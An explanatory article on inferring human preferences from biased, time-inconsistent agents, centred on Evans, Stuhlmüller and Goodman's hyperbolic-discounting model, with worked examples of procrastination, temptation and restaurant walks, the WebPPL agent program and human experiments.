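# Inferring human preferences from time-inconsistent agents: the work of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman

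## Why biased choices mislead a program that learns preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the reward that would explain the behaviour of an agent, often a person. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans note in an essay on IRL's pitfalls that much of the interest from AI safety comes from that proposal.

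People often act against what they want. They put off work they care about and break resolutions they meant to keep. A program that treats every choice as a sign of preference will misjudge what such people want. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) try to correct this by giving the program a model of the person's errors as well as their goals.

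The idea goes back to Owain Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis in MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. One of its three chapters deals with agents who have false beliefs or abandon their own plans. His paper with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, both then at Stanford, followed in February 2016 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The project was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research. One of the project's stated aims was to ask whether an AI could learn all of human values this way. The same work led to an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. Its agents are short programs that readers can edit and run in the browser.

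### Utilities, policies and noisy choice

A utility function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the agent values it. IRL papers usually call this a reward function. In one of the textbook's examples, Tom is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant. A bad meal has a utility of −10 for him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The probabilities of a bad, good and spectacular meal are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at the Italian restaurant and 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 at the French one. Expected utility, the sum of each utility times its probability, is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French, so a perfectly rational Tom always chooses the French restaurant.

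Real people are less reliable, and most work in IRL therefore adds some noise. The usual form is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It says that an agent in state s takes action a with probability

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU_s[a])

where EU_s[a] is the expected utility of a in s. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing by the sum over all available actions turns the right-hand side into probabilities. The parameter α sets the noise. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows towards infinity it always picks the best action. With α = 1, Tom goes to the French restaurant about 89% of the time. With α = 3 he goes there 99.8% of the time, and with α = 0.1 only 55%.

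Most decisions worth studying come in sequences, where the value of a step depends on the steps after it. The expected utility then refers to itself:

EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + E[EU_s′[a′]]

The first term is the utility of acting now. The second is the average utility of everything that follows, taken over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The action a′ is a forecast, because the agent has to predict its own later actions in order to plan. This calculation produces a policy, which gives an action (or the probabilities of several) for every state, including states the agent will try to avoid.

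In such problems, a softmax agent rarely makes mistakes that greatly reduce its utility. The textbook gives the example of Alice, a hiker whose shorter route to a mountain peak runs along the top of a steep slope. If Alice chooses by softmax, she is inconsistent between routes that differ little in utility, but she rarely falls, because an action's probability depends exponentially on its expected utility and falling has a very low utility.

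IRL runs the model in reverse. In the Bayesian version, which cognitive scientists call Bayesian inverse planning, the observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function R and multiplies it by the probability that R gives to each observed action:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) · ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

The factors in the product are softmax probabilities. Suppose an observer assumes α = 1 and thinks it equally likely that a colleague values tea one unit above coffee or coffee one unit above tea. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds that the colleague prefers tea by e, about 2.7, and each cup of coffee divides them by e. Under this model, a colleague who does prefer tea will pick it 73% of the time, so the tea choices soon outweigh the mistaken coffee choices and lead the observer to the right answer, provided the mistakes are random.

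### Random error and systematic error

The textbook's counterexample is Fred, who smokes every day. He has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows what smoking does to his health and, from experience, what the cravings are like.

By the same arithmetic as in the tea example, after ten days of smoking the odds that Fred values smoking above abstaining are about 22,000 to one. Assuming noisier choices does not correct the inference, because with two options the softmax rule never makes the worse one more likely than the better one, whatever the value of α. The observer therefore cannot infer that someone who takes an action every day values it less than the alternative. At most, the observer can set α near zero and attribute Fred's smoking to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for ten identical days in a row.

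Softmax may suit other kinds of error, such as those in throwing a ball or judging where a distant sound came from. Fred's error is systematic and predictable. The textbook lists other systematic errors, including finishing an assignment just before the deadline after planning to finish early, and forgetting a random password that one never tried to memorise. People who make such errors need not behave erratically elsewhere, though a high noise level would imply that they do.

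False beliefs explain much odd behaviour but, according to the textbook, not Fred's. A man who walks to a closed café probably wanted a coffee and did not know it had closed, and a model that allows for ignorance can infer his preference correctly. For false beliefs to explain Fred's smoking, he would have to believe for a few minutes at a time that smoking is a good idea, then drop the belief when he finishes the cigarette. But beliefs in these models change only when the agent observes something, and Fred has observed nothing new. His craving changes what he wants at that moment but gives him no information about the world.

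The misreading is dangerous because the mistaken model still predicts well. Its prediction that Fred will smoke tomorrow is right nearly every day, so a program that checks itself only against Fred's next action finds no error. Steinhardt and Evans give a clearer example, in which someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that has the goal right but makes a small mistake about how the work leads to it could easily score lower. Selecting models only for accuracy would then keep the one that is wrong about the person's values.

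In that case the error becomes clear when circumstances change. Once a short cut to the goal opens up, the person takes it and the first model fails. Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, Bob, is a harder case. He would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking then predicts his actions correctly in imagined situations as well as real ones. Steinhardt and Evans still think that an AI assistant should not offer him cigarettes at odd moments, and they conclude that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning values. They acknowledge that they base their judgement about Bob on ordinary human experience of addiction, not on his record of choices. A later section discusses how much can be inferred from a record of choices alone.

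### Hyperbolic discounting

To do better than softmax, a program needs a definite account of the bias. For Fred, and for procrastinators, the leading candidate is a quirk in how people weigh the future. Nearly everyone prefers a good thing sooner to the same thing later, and a discount function describes by how much. Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome at delay d receives the weight

1 / (1 + kd)

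where a larger k means more impatience. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with k = 1, delays in days, and a choice between $100 and $110 one day later. If the $100 is available now, it counts in full, while tomorrow's $110 counts as 110/2 = 55, and the agent takes the $100. If the same pair lies a month off, the $100 on day 30 counts as 100/31 and the $110 on day 31 as 110/32. Now the larger sum wins.

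| Days until the $100 | Weighted value of $100 | Weighted value of $110, a day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | $100 |

The agent who plans today to wait for the $110 will change its mind when the $100 is nine days away, and on day 30 it will take the $100. Economists call an agent time-inconsistent when it makes a plan and later abandons it without having received new information. A hyperbolic discounter with parameter k switches when the $100 is 10 − 1/k days away, so one with k below 0.1 prefers the $110 throughout.

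Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, never produces such a reversal. It gives an outcome at delay d the weight δ^d, for some δ between 0 and 1. The $110 then stands to the $100 in the ratio

110 · δ^(d+1) / (100 · δ^d) = 1.1 · δ

and the delay d has dropped out. An agent with δ = 0.95 values the two sums at about $21 and $22 from a month away, and at $100 and about $105 when the day arrives. The amounts change a great deal, but the order does not. Crawford (2012), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, states the general rule: anyone who discounts exponentially and prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 the corresponding ratio is 1.1 · (1 + d)/(2 + d), which climbs from 0.55 at no delay towards 1.1 at long delays and crosses 1 on the way. The economist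 Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that the exponential is the only smooth discount function free of reversals. Human time preferences would have to follow one exact mathematical form to be consistent, and the textbook therefore finds it unsurprising that they are not.

Suppose a cigarette gives Fred 10 units of pleasure at once and 15 units of harm a day later, and that k = 1. The cigarette in his hand is worth 10 − 15/2 = 2.5, so he smokes it. A cigarette a week from now is worth 10/8 − 15/9, or about −0.4, so he sincerely intends to quit by then. When the week has passed, that cigarette is worth 2.5 to him, and he smokes it too. He ends up smoking every day, even though his utility function gives each cigarette a total of −5. An exponential discounter who cared little enough about tomorrow (δ below two thirds) would also smoke daily, but he would be equally happy to smoke next week and would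 have no wish to stop. Fred's failed attempts to quit suggest that he discounts hyperbolically. The textbook calls such agents Naive if they do not foresee their own reversals and Sophisticated if they do.

### The value-learning problem

Evans and colleagues expect AI systems to help with choices that need more information or longer plans than a person can manage, and people will hand over such choices only to systems that reliably act on what they want. Formal descriptions of human preferences in complicated domains are hard to write, so the systems have to learn those preferences from what people do. Nobody observes a utility function directly, and every inference from choices to values depends on an assumption about how the two are related. Where that assumption is false, more data of the same kind can make the program more confident in a wrong answer, as it did with Fred.

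The common assumptions about how people's preferences relate to their behaviour remain simple. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three: that the agent is optimal, that it follows the Boltzmann rule, or that it maximises causal entropy. They observe that the real relation is far more complex than any of these. A decade after the AAAI paper, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, still describe inverse reinforcement learning as assuming an approximately optimal human. They call this a serious limitation when people are still learning how to act well, such as a film viewer who does not yet know which genres she likes.

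The same assumption has spread well beyond IRL. Developers train large language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers and a program infers a reward from their verdicts. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

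P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(β · (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This is the softmax rule for two options, with β in place of α, and it treats departures from the true reward as uniform noise. Horter and colleagues object that human judgements deviate in systematic ways, and they list hyperbolic discounting as one cause. They use a language model to rate how likely each judgement is to reflect a bias, and they lower β in training for the suspect ones. This limits the influence of biased judgements, but it also discards what could be learned from them. Fred's smoking and his attempts to quit are together good evidence of what he values, if the observer knows how his discounting works. Evans and colleagues try to use such evidence by including the bias in their model of the agent and inferring it together with the preferences.

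## How to model an agent that abandons its own plans

A discount curve gives the present value of an outcome at any delay, but a model of a person who faces several steps must also include her forecast of what she will do at the later ones. A hyperbolic discounter can get that forecast right or wrong. Evans and colleagues illustrate both cases with a small street map on which people look for somewhere to eat.

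Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe. The route passes a donut shop, and she stops there and eats a donut. Another branch of the shop was closer to her starting point, so her walk is inefficient whether she wanted a donut or the cafe. Beth has similar preferences, but she foresees that she would stop for a donut and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. On the textbook's version of the map, the direct route to the cafe takes seven steps and Beth's detour takes nine. The donut shop where Alice stops is five steps from the start, and the other branch is four.

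Alice is a Naive agent and Beth a Sophisticated one. In the formal model a single term separates them.

### Adding a delay to the choice rule

Evans and colleagues add one variable, a delay d, to the standard agent's softmax rule and to its formula for expected utility. Evans and colleagues' slides for a talk on the paper explain it as how far in the future the action would take place. The formulas become

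C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU_s,d[a])

EU_s,d[a] = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_s′,d+1[a′]]

The first term multiplies the utility of the action by its hyperbolic weight. The second term covers the next state s′ and action a′ and raises the delay by one, so later utilities count for less. The agent therefore values the whole path as it looks from the present.

The remaining question is which a′ the agent expects. With "~" meaning "drawn from", the answers are

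Naive: a′ ~ C(s′, d+1)

Sophisticated: a′ ~ C(s′, 0)

When either agent actually acts, the delay d is 0. The Naive agent, however, predicts its next choice as if the next state will still be one step away when it makes that choice. In fact it will be in that state, where discounting is steepest, so it underestimates how strongly it will favor immediate outcomes. With k = 1, putting off an immediate outcome by one step cuts its weight from 1 to 0.5, while putting off an outcome four steps away by one more step cuts its weight only from 0.2 to 0.17.

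The Sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly because it simulates each one at delay 0, as it will when the time comes. But it still values the consequences of those choices by their delay measured from today, so it can foresee a decision and disapprove of it. If k = 0, every weight is 1, so delay has no effect and the Naive and Sophisticated agents are both identical to the standard agent.

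### The program

Evans and colleagues wrote the model in WebPPL, a programming language for models that contain random choices. The Naive agent takes about twenty lines of code, in two functions that call each other.

`agent` takes a state and a delay and returns a probability for each action. It starts with all actions equally likely, then weights each by the exponential of α times its expected utility, which it gets from `expUtility`. `expUtility` takes a state, an action and a delay, and returns 0 if the state is final. Otherwise it computes the discounted utility of the action, draws the next state, calls `agent` to draw the next action, and calls itself on that state and action with `delay+1`. The call to `agent` also uses `delay+1`, which makes the agent Naive; changing only that argument to 0 makes it Sophisticated.

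As written, the program would be very slow, because the number of possible sequences of actions and states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. It would also repeat much of its work. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent on a line can step left, step right or stay put. The agent can be back where it started after two steps in three ways, so the program would work out the same decision three times. If the program stores each result for reuse, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and the total time.

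The delay is also useful for modeling other kinds of short-sightedness. The textbook describes an agent that, like Alice, has a wrong model of its future self. It plans as if it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. Suppose this agent is looking for dinner in a foreign city and knows that, of two restaurants a few blocks away, one is great and the other is bad. It could tell which is which by looking through the windows. But if the walk is longer than the cutoff, the agent plans as if looking would teach it nothing, and it may settle for a place it already knows.

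### Adding false beliefs

So far the agent knows everything about its surroundings. To drop that assumption, Evans and colleagues replace the known state with a probability distribution p(s), which represents the agent's beliefs. When the agent makes an observation o, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) · p(o | s)

The agent's expected utility is then an average over the states it considers possible, with the same hyperbolic weights as before. The agent now forecasts its next action from its updated beliefs and the next observation, again using delay d+1 if it is Naive and 0 if it is Sophisticated.

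The model now covers both people who walk to a closed shop by mistake and people like Alice, who learn nothing new on the way. An agent can have both problems, because the model treats beliefs and discounting separately.

### The walk in numbers

In these examples each restaurant has two utilities. The agent receives one on arrival, for how good the food tastes, and the other a step later, for how the agent feels after the meal. This makes it easy to describe a temptation, which is pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

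The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let k = 1, and let α be so large that the agent always takes the better option. A donut gives +10 on arrival and −10 one step later. The cafe gives −10 on arrival and +20 one step later, and it lies three steps beyond the donut shop. Without discounting, the donut is worth 0 in total and the cafe 10. From a starting point four steps before the shop, the discounted values are

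donut: 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33

cafe: −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97

Both Alice and Beth would therefore rather eat at the cafe. As a walker gets closer, both values rise, but the donut's rises faster:

| Steps to the donut shop | Value of the donut | Value of the cafe | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.97 | cafe |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.07 | cafe |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.19 | cafe |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 | donut |

Alice uses the wrong delay when she forecasts her choice in the last row. She imagines herself one step from the shop but keeps the weights that apply at the start, so she compares 0.33 with 0.97 and expects to walk on. When she gets there, she compares 1.67 with 1.33 and goes into the shop.

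Using the numbers in the last row, Beth predicts that the direct route would end in a donut, which is worth 0.33 to her now. A detour would get her to the cafe in nine steps instead of seven, and its value at the start is −10/10 + 20/11 = 0.82. Walking directly to the cafe would be worth more, 0.97, but she knows she would not get there that way, so she takes the detour.

Without the detour, Beth would have to choose between donut shops. She would go straight to the nearer branch, three steps from the start, because it would be worth 0.50 to her, compared with 0.33 for the one on the way to the cafe. Evans and colleagues also mention that if she values the cafe highly enough, she can correctly predict that she will resist the donuts. With these numbers, the cafe's later benefit would have to be above 22 instead of 20.

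### Which discount curve

The textbook uses the hyperbola because it is simple and well studied, and notes that other curves can replace it. The main rival is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which, as Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) write it, outcomes at successive delays receive the weights

1, βδ, βδ², …

Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β, when below 1, further reduces the value of everything that is not happening now. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* points out that economists who say "hyperbolic discounting" commonly do not mean a hyperbola.

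The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin use this form in their 1999 article *Doing It Now or Later*, which gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, nearly everyone would pick the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most would put the work off. If δ = 1, the discounted hours in February are 7β and 8β, so the seven hours are better whatever β is. On 1 April they are 7 and 8β, so anyone with β below 7/8 postpones.

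Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has separate parameters for long-run patience (δ) and the pull of the present (β), while hyperbolic discounting uses a single parameter, k, for both. It is also easier to handle mathematically. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2025) derive an explicit formula for an agent's behaviour in tasks where it makes progress towards a goal, which earlier work had done only for δ = 1.

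The two curves can differ in when temptation begins. In the donut example with δ = 1, both meals are in the future one step before the shop, so β reduces them equally. The cafe is then worth 10β and the donut 0. The donut's value rises to 10 − 10β only at the door, where the first bite is immediate, and it exceeds the cafe's if β is below one half. Under the hyperbola, the donut becomes more attractive relative to the cafe with every step, which is a reason to prefer the hyperbola if people weaken well before a temptation is within reach.

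There is also some doubt about what either curve measures. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found in *Complexity and Time* that the hyperbolic pattern is strongest among people who choose inconsistently and are unsure of their own valuations. The pattern grew stronger when the experimenters made the task more complex, and it appeared almost unchanged in tasks with similar calculations but no delays. Part of a person's measured k may therefore reflect difficulty in working out what a delayed payment is worth rather than impatience, though this difficulty would still make their choices depart from exponential discounting.

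Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model a borrower whose discount factor varies at random and who may overestimate the chance of being patient later. Such a borrower can abandon a plan because they misjudged how patient they would be, even though the model has no time-inconsistent preferences. One limiting case corresponds to the fully naive quasi-hyperbolic borrower.

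### Naive, Sophisticated or resolute

O'Donoghue and Rabin find evidence for both Naive and Sophisticated behaviour. People pay for alcohol clinics and join Christmas clubs, savings schemes that lock their money away. Only someone who expects to be tempted would limit their options this way. But people also repeatedly fail to give up smoking or tempting food while predicting they will have the willpower tomorrow, as Fred the smoker does. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly Naive and partly Sophisticated, and they mention an intermediate type who expects to be biased but underestimates how much. Evans and colleagues model only the two extremes.

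Foresight helps with some tasks, such as writing a paper, where the effort comes first and the reward later. A Naive person can put off such a task repeatedly, each time expecting to do it tomorrow, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a tiny bias can then lead to large losses. A Sophisticated person knows how much they would really lose by delaying.

When the reward comes first, foresight can make things worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and that someone can see one film on one of three Saturdays. The films are worth 6, 10 and 16. On the first Saturday, a Naive person compares 6 now with half of 16, which is 8, and waits. On the second, she compares 10 with 8 and goes. A Sophisticated person knows on the first Saturday that she would give in on the second, so waiting is worth only half of 10, or 5, to her. That is less than 6, so she sees the worst film.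 Beth does better because she can bind herself by taking a detour. Without it, she too would give in early, at the nearer donut shop.

A modeller can also assume that the agent is resolute, meaning that it makes a plan at the start and keeps to it. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, set out models of all three types, because agents whose preferences change over time have no single best policy. In their example, an agent chooses between joining a gym and going home. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining and exercising is better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1,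 so going home is better.

| Agent | Delay at which it expects to make a later choice | Delay at which it makes that choice | Restaurant example | Gym example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | steps from now | 0 | heads for the cafe, eats a donut | joins, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 | takes the detour to the cafe | never joins |
| Resolute | steps from the start | steps from the start | walks past the donut shop to the cafe | joins and exercises |

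A resolute agent behaves exactly as a Naive agent expects itself to behave. This model suits people who keep their resolutions, but it cannot explain Alice or Fred, because a resolute agent never abandons a plan. It also makes behaviour depend on when the plan began, which an observer may not know. Two resolute agents with the same preferences, standing on the same corner, may go different ways because one set out earlier.

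### Temptation as a conflict between two systems

All the agents so far have one utility function and run into trouble because of timing. In psychology, a common alternative divides decision-making into system 1, which is fast and automatic, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives each system its own reward function, r₁ and r₂, and makes self-control costly. The person chooses the action a that maximises

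r₂(a) − ψ · (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

where a* is the best action by system 1's standard and ψ is the price of overriding it.

In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1's rewards are 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale, and system 2's are −1 and 1. The donut needs no self-control and scores −1. The kale does need it and scores 1 − ψ, so the dieter drinks the kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the dieter chooses today what to have tomorrow, each system discounts its rewards by its own factor, γ₁ or γ₂, with γ₁ smaller, and the limit on ψ rises to 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.9, the limit is 3.6, so a dieter with ψ = 3 eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same reversal, but here each system discounts exponentially.

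For longer plans, Peysakhovich also distinguishes a naive from a sophisticated version, but here the difference lies in system 1. The naive version calculates today's cost of self-control as if system 1 will control every choice from tomorrow on, while the sophisticated version takes future compromises into account.

Peysakhovich sees two advantages in the two-system model over hyperbolic models. First, it can apply to choices that involve no delay, because the two systems also seem to differ over risk, generosity and moral decisions. Second, it gives a clear standard for whether an intervention helps someone. In a hyperbolic model, Alice at the start of her walk and Alice at the donut shop disagree about what is best, and the modeller has to decide whose view counts. In the two-system model, the standard is system 2's rewards, but only because Peysakhovich assumes that they represent the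 person's true utility. The model also needs two reward functions, two discount factors and a penalty for using self-control, while Evans and colleagues' agent needs one utility function and k, so an observer has more to infer from the same few choices.

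## How to infer preferences and biases together, and how the results were tested

Someone who watches Alice walk into the donut shop does not know what she likes, how impatient she is or whether she foresaw the stop. Evans and colleagues treat all of these as unknown and infer them together. They describe an agent by five components:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

The beliefs p(s), utilities U, discount rate k and noise α come from the agent model. The new component Y is the agent's type, which fixes whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it is Naive or Sophisticated. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible agent in the light of the observed actions a:

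P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

The observer begins with the prior P(θ). Evans and colleagues let each component of θ vary independently within a fixed range and treat all values in that range as equally likely. The likelihood P(a | θ) is again a product of softmax probabilities, one for each observed action, all at delay 0. Beliefs, utilities, k and α are continuous, so the program replaces each with a grid of values. It multiplies prior by likelihood for every combination on the grid, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

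The program computes the probability that the agent prefers the cafe by adding up the probabilities of all the possible agents on the grid that prefer it. The grid also includes agents without any bias, so the program can infer that a person plans well.

### A task left until the last day

The textbook chapter *Joint inference of biases and preferences I* applies this method to procrastination. Someone has a task with a deadline on day 10. Doing the work carries a penalty of 1 and brings a reward a day later, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The person waits eight times and does the work on day 9, the last day on which the reward can arrive in time. The observer knows both penalties and must infer the reward, the noise and the discount rate.

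The grid has eight rewards between 0.5 and 8, five noise levels, and five discount rates (0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4), which makes 200 agents. All the discounters are Naive. The chapter compares this model with one that assumes no discounting and so contains only the 40 agents with a discount rate of 0.

Take an agent with a reward of 4, k = 2 and very little noise. On day 1 its options are worth

work now: −1 + 4/3 = 0.33

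work tomorrow: −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45

The agent waits, expecting to work the next day, but the next day the comparison comes out the same way. By day 9 the reward has shrunk to 3.2 and the agent can no longer postpone the task. Working is now worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07 and not working is worth 0, so the agent does the task. An agent with the same reward and no discounting would start on day 1, because working then is worth 3 and waiting until day 2 is worth 2.9.

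The Naive agent therefore produces the observed sequence with a probability close to 1. An agent that doesn't discount and has a reward of 4 can produce it only through noise. At α = 1, this agent waits on a given day with a probability of about 0.45, so the probability that it waits eight days in a row is about 0.0016.

After seeing the eight waits, the observer has to predict what happens next. The model without discounting assigns almost all its probability to the person not caring enough about the task, because the only low-noise agents on its grid that wait so long have a reward of 0.5, which is too small to outweigh the effort of the work. It gives last-minute work a probability of 0.005. The model that allows discounting gives about 0.2, which reflects how many combinations of reward and k lead to last-minute work. Without noise, 16 of the 40 combinations wait until day 9, and four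 of those 16 then do the work. Of the other twelve, five have a reward of 0.5 and seven discount too steeply for their reward. For example, with k = 4 and a reward of 4, working on day 9 is worth −1 + 3.2/5 = −0.36.

When the person then does the work, the model without discounting revises nearly all its estimates. It now infers a reward that far outweighs the effort, and extreme noise to explain why the person passed up a good option day after day. The model with discounting raises its estimate of the reward but barely changes its estimate of the noise. Among the 16 combinations in which the person waits, the average reward is about 3. Among the four of these in which the person later works, it is about 6.

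A probability of 0.2 is still a poor forecast for something that happened, though much better than 0.005. The example also favours the discounting model, because a Naive agent produces exactly this sequence. The chapter's justification for the choice is that people typically leave work to the last day.

Evans and colleagues use a related case in their slides, in which the work never gets done. On the first of eight days, you promise to comment on a friend's paper, and you then put it off for the other seven. Having promised lowers your utility very slightly each day, doing the work lowers it by 1, and once the work is done you gain R every day. Without noise or discounting, you would promise only if you were going to do the work, which you would do if R were above about one sixth. A model without discounting can therefore explain the promise only as a random error. A model with discounting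 can explain it as the behavior of a Naive agent, who promises sincerely and then delays. The inferred value you place on helping is low under both models, but it is higher under the one that allows discounting, because impatience explains part of the neglect.

### How much one task can reveal

Even a perfect observer can learn only a limited amount from the procrastination problem. Without noise, as before, the agent starts work on day 1 under 24 of the 40 combinations, waits and then works under four, and never works under twelve. If all 40 are equally likely, the observer starts with 5.3 bits of uncertainty, and seeing which of the three outcomes occurs removes 1.3 bits on average, a quantity called the expected information gain.

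In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity to choose tasks before collecting any data. In their task, a player pays to uncover rewards on a branching tree and then picks a path through it. They simulate players and try to infer how many steps ahead each one plans and how much it remembers. Only some trees made these limits clear, and no single tree was best for every purpose.

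The textbook chapter's other example shows how the length of a task changes the meaning of a choice. A person chooses repeatedly between two machines, one of which always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the person thinks there is a 70% chance that it gives nothing. They choose the chocolate on the first try.

If the person plans well, starting with chocolate is strong evidence that they like it, because one try at the other machine might have led to champagne on every later turn. Suppose champagne is worth 20. A good planner with two tries starts with chocolate only if it is worth more than about 9, and with ten tries only if it is worth more than about 16. Someone who looks just one step ahead starts with chocolate if it is worth more than 0.3 × 20 = 6, however many tries remain. A model that assumes good planning therefore infers a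 stronger preference for chocolate the longer the game is, while a model that allows for short-sighted planning can explain the choice that way instead.

### Inferences from the restaurant walks

Evans and colleagues first run the inference on Alice's walk, assuming that she knows the area and that the two donut shops are identical. The program finds two explanations, that her choices are very noisy or that she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. With the numbers used for her walk in the previous section, the later benefit of the cafe must be between about 16 and 22. She would go straight to the nearer donut shop if the benefit were lower and resist the donut if it were higher.

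What we can infer about Beth's preferences from her detour similarly depends on how impatient she is. If she cared little for the cafe, she would have gone for a donut. If she cared a lot about it and discounted only mildly, she could have taken the direct route without giving in. The detour makes most sense if she cares enough about the cafe to avoid the donut shop, but discounts steeply enough that she would give in if she passed it.

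Beth's beliefs matter as well. Her detour passes a noodle shop, and Evans and colleagues consider the case where the shop is closed and she may not know it. She might have been on her way to eat noodles and settled for the cafe. The program gives this explanation a high probability only for agents that like noodles and expect the shop to be open. If an agent expects the shop to be closed, the walk is no evidence of whether it likes noodles. A program that inferred tastes and beliefs separately would miss this connection.

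In the last example, the program's input is three walks by the same agent, who eats donuts twice and makes Beth's detour to the cafe once. The program assigns a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. A Sophisticated agent can prefer the cafe and still eat donuts when there is no route around the shop, while an agent that prefers donuts has no reason to make the detour. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise.

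This is the paper's clearest case of an inference that goes against a simple count of choices. The inference is weak, since a probability of 0.59 means odds of about 1.4 to 1. The probability also depends on the prior, and rises if the observer starts out thinking that very noisy agents are less likely.

### Three experiments with people

To test the program, Evans and colleagues showed people the same walks and compared their conclusions with the program's.

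The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one for Alice's walk and one for Beth's. They knew that the agent was familiar with the area, and they had already seen two walks that suggested she liked the cafe. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, ahead of a wish for variety and a simple liking for donuts or long walks. The explanations were among the most common that people had written in a pilot study. But the two earlier walks had already shown participants which restaurant the agent liked, so the experiment tests how people explain a lapse and gives little evidence about whether they can work out the preference behind it.

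In the second experiment, participants saw only one walk, knew nothing about the agent's tastes and could not assume that its beliefs were correct. Thirty-one people explained a version of Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained a version of Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched properties of the model, such as "does not know the nearer donut shop is open" or "is Naive". They scored each property by how probable the walk was, on average, for agents that had it. For both walks, the top three properties were the same for people and the model. With four properties to rank, this would happen by chance a quarter of the time for each walk.

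False beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than time inconsistency as explanations, both with people and in the model. In the model, this is because the score is an average over all the utilities the prior allows. If Alice does not know about the nearer shop, almost any strong liking for donuts explains her route, whereas temptation explains it only if the benefit of the cafe falls in a narrow band. If the prior spread that benefit evenly from 0 to 50, the band from 16 to 22 would contain only about an eighth of the Naive agents, and the rest would have walked somewhere else. Explanations that need finely tuned values get a lower average, so from one walk the program is more likely to infer that Alice likes donuts than that she was tempted on her way to the cafe. Temptation becomes the better explanation once other evidence rules out ignorance, as it did in the first experiment.

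In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and said which restaurant the agent preferred. The cafe was the answer of 54%, against the model's 0.59. The paper gives this result a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, which appears to be a mistake. For 50 single judgements,

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.07

is one standard error, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide on each side. It runs from roughly 40% to 68% and includes an even split. In numbers of people, the majority was 27 to 23.

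The experiment is evidence against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, because nearly everyone would then have said donuts. It cannot establish that most people infer a preference for the cafe.

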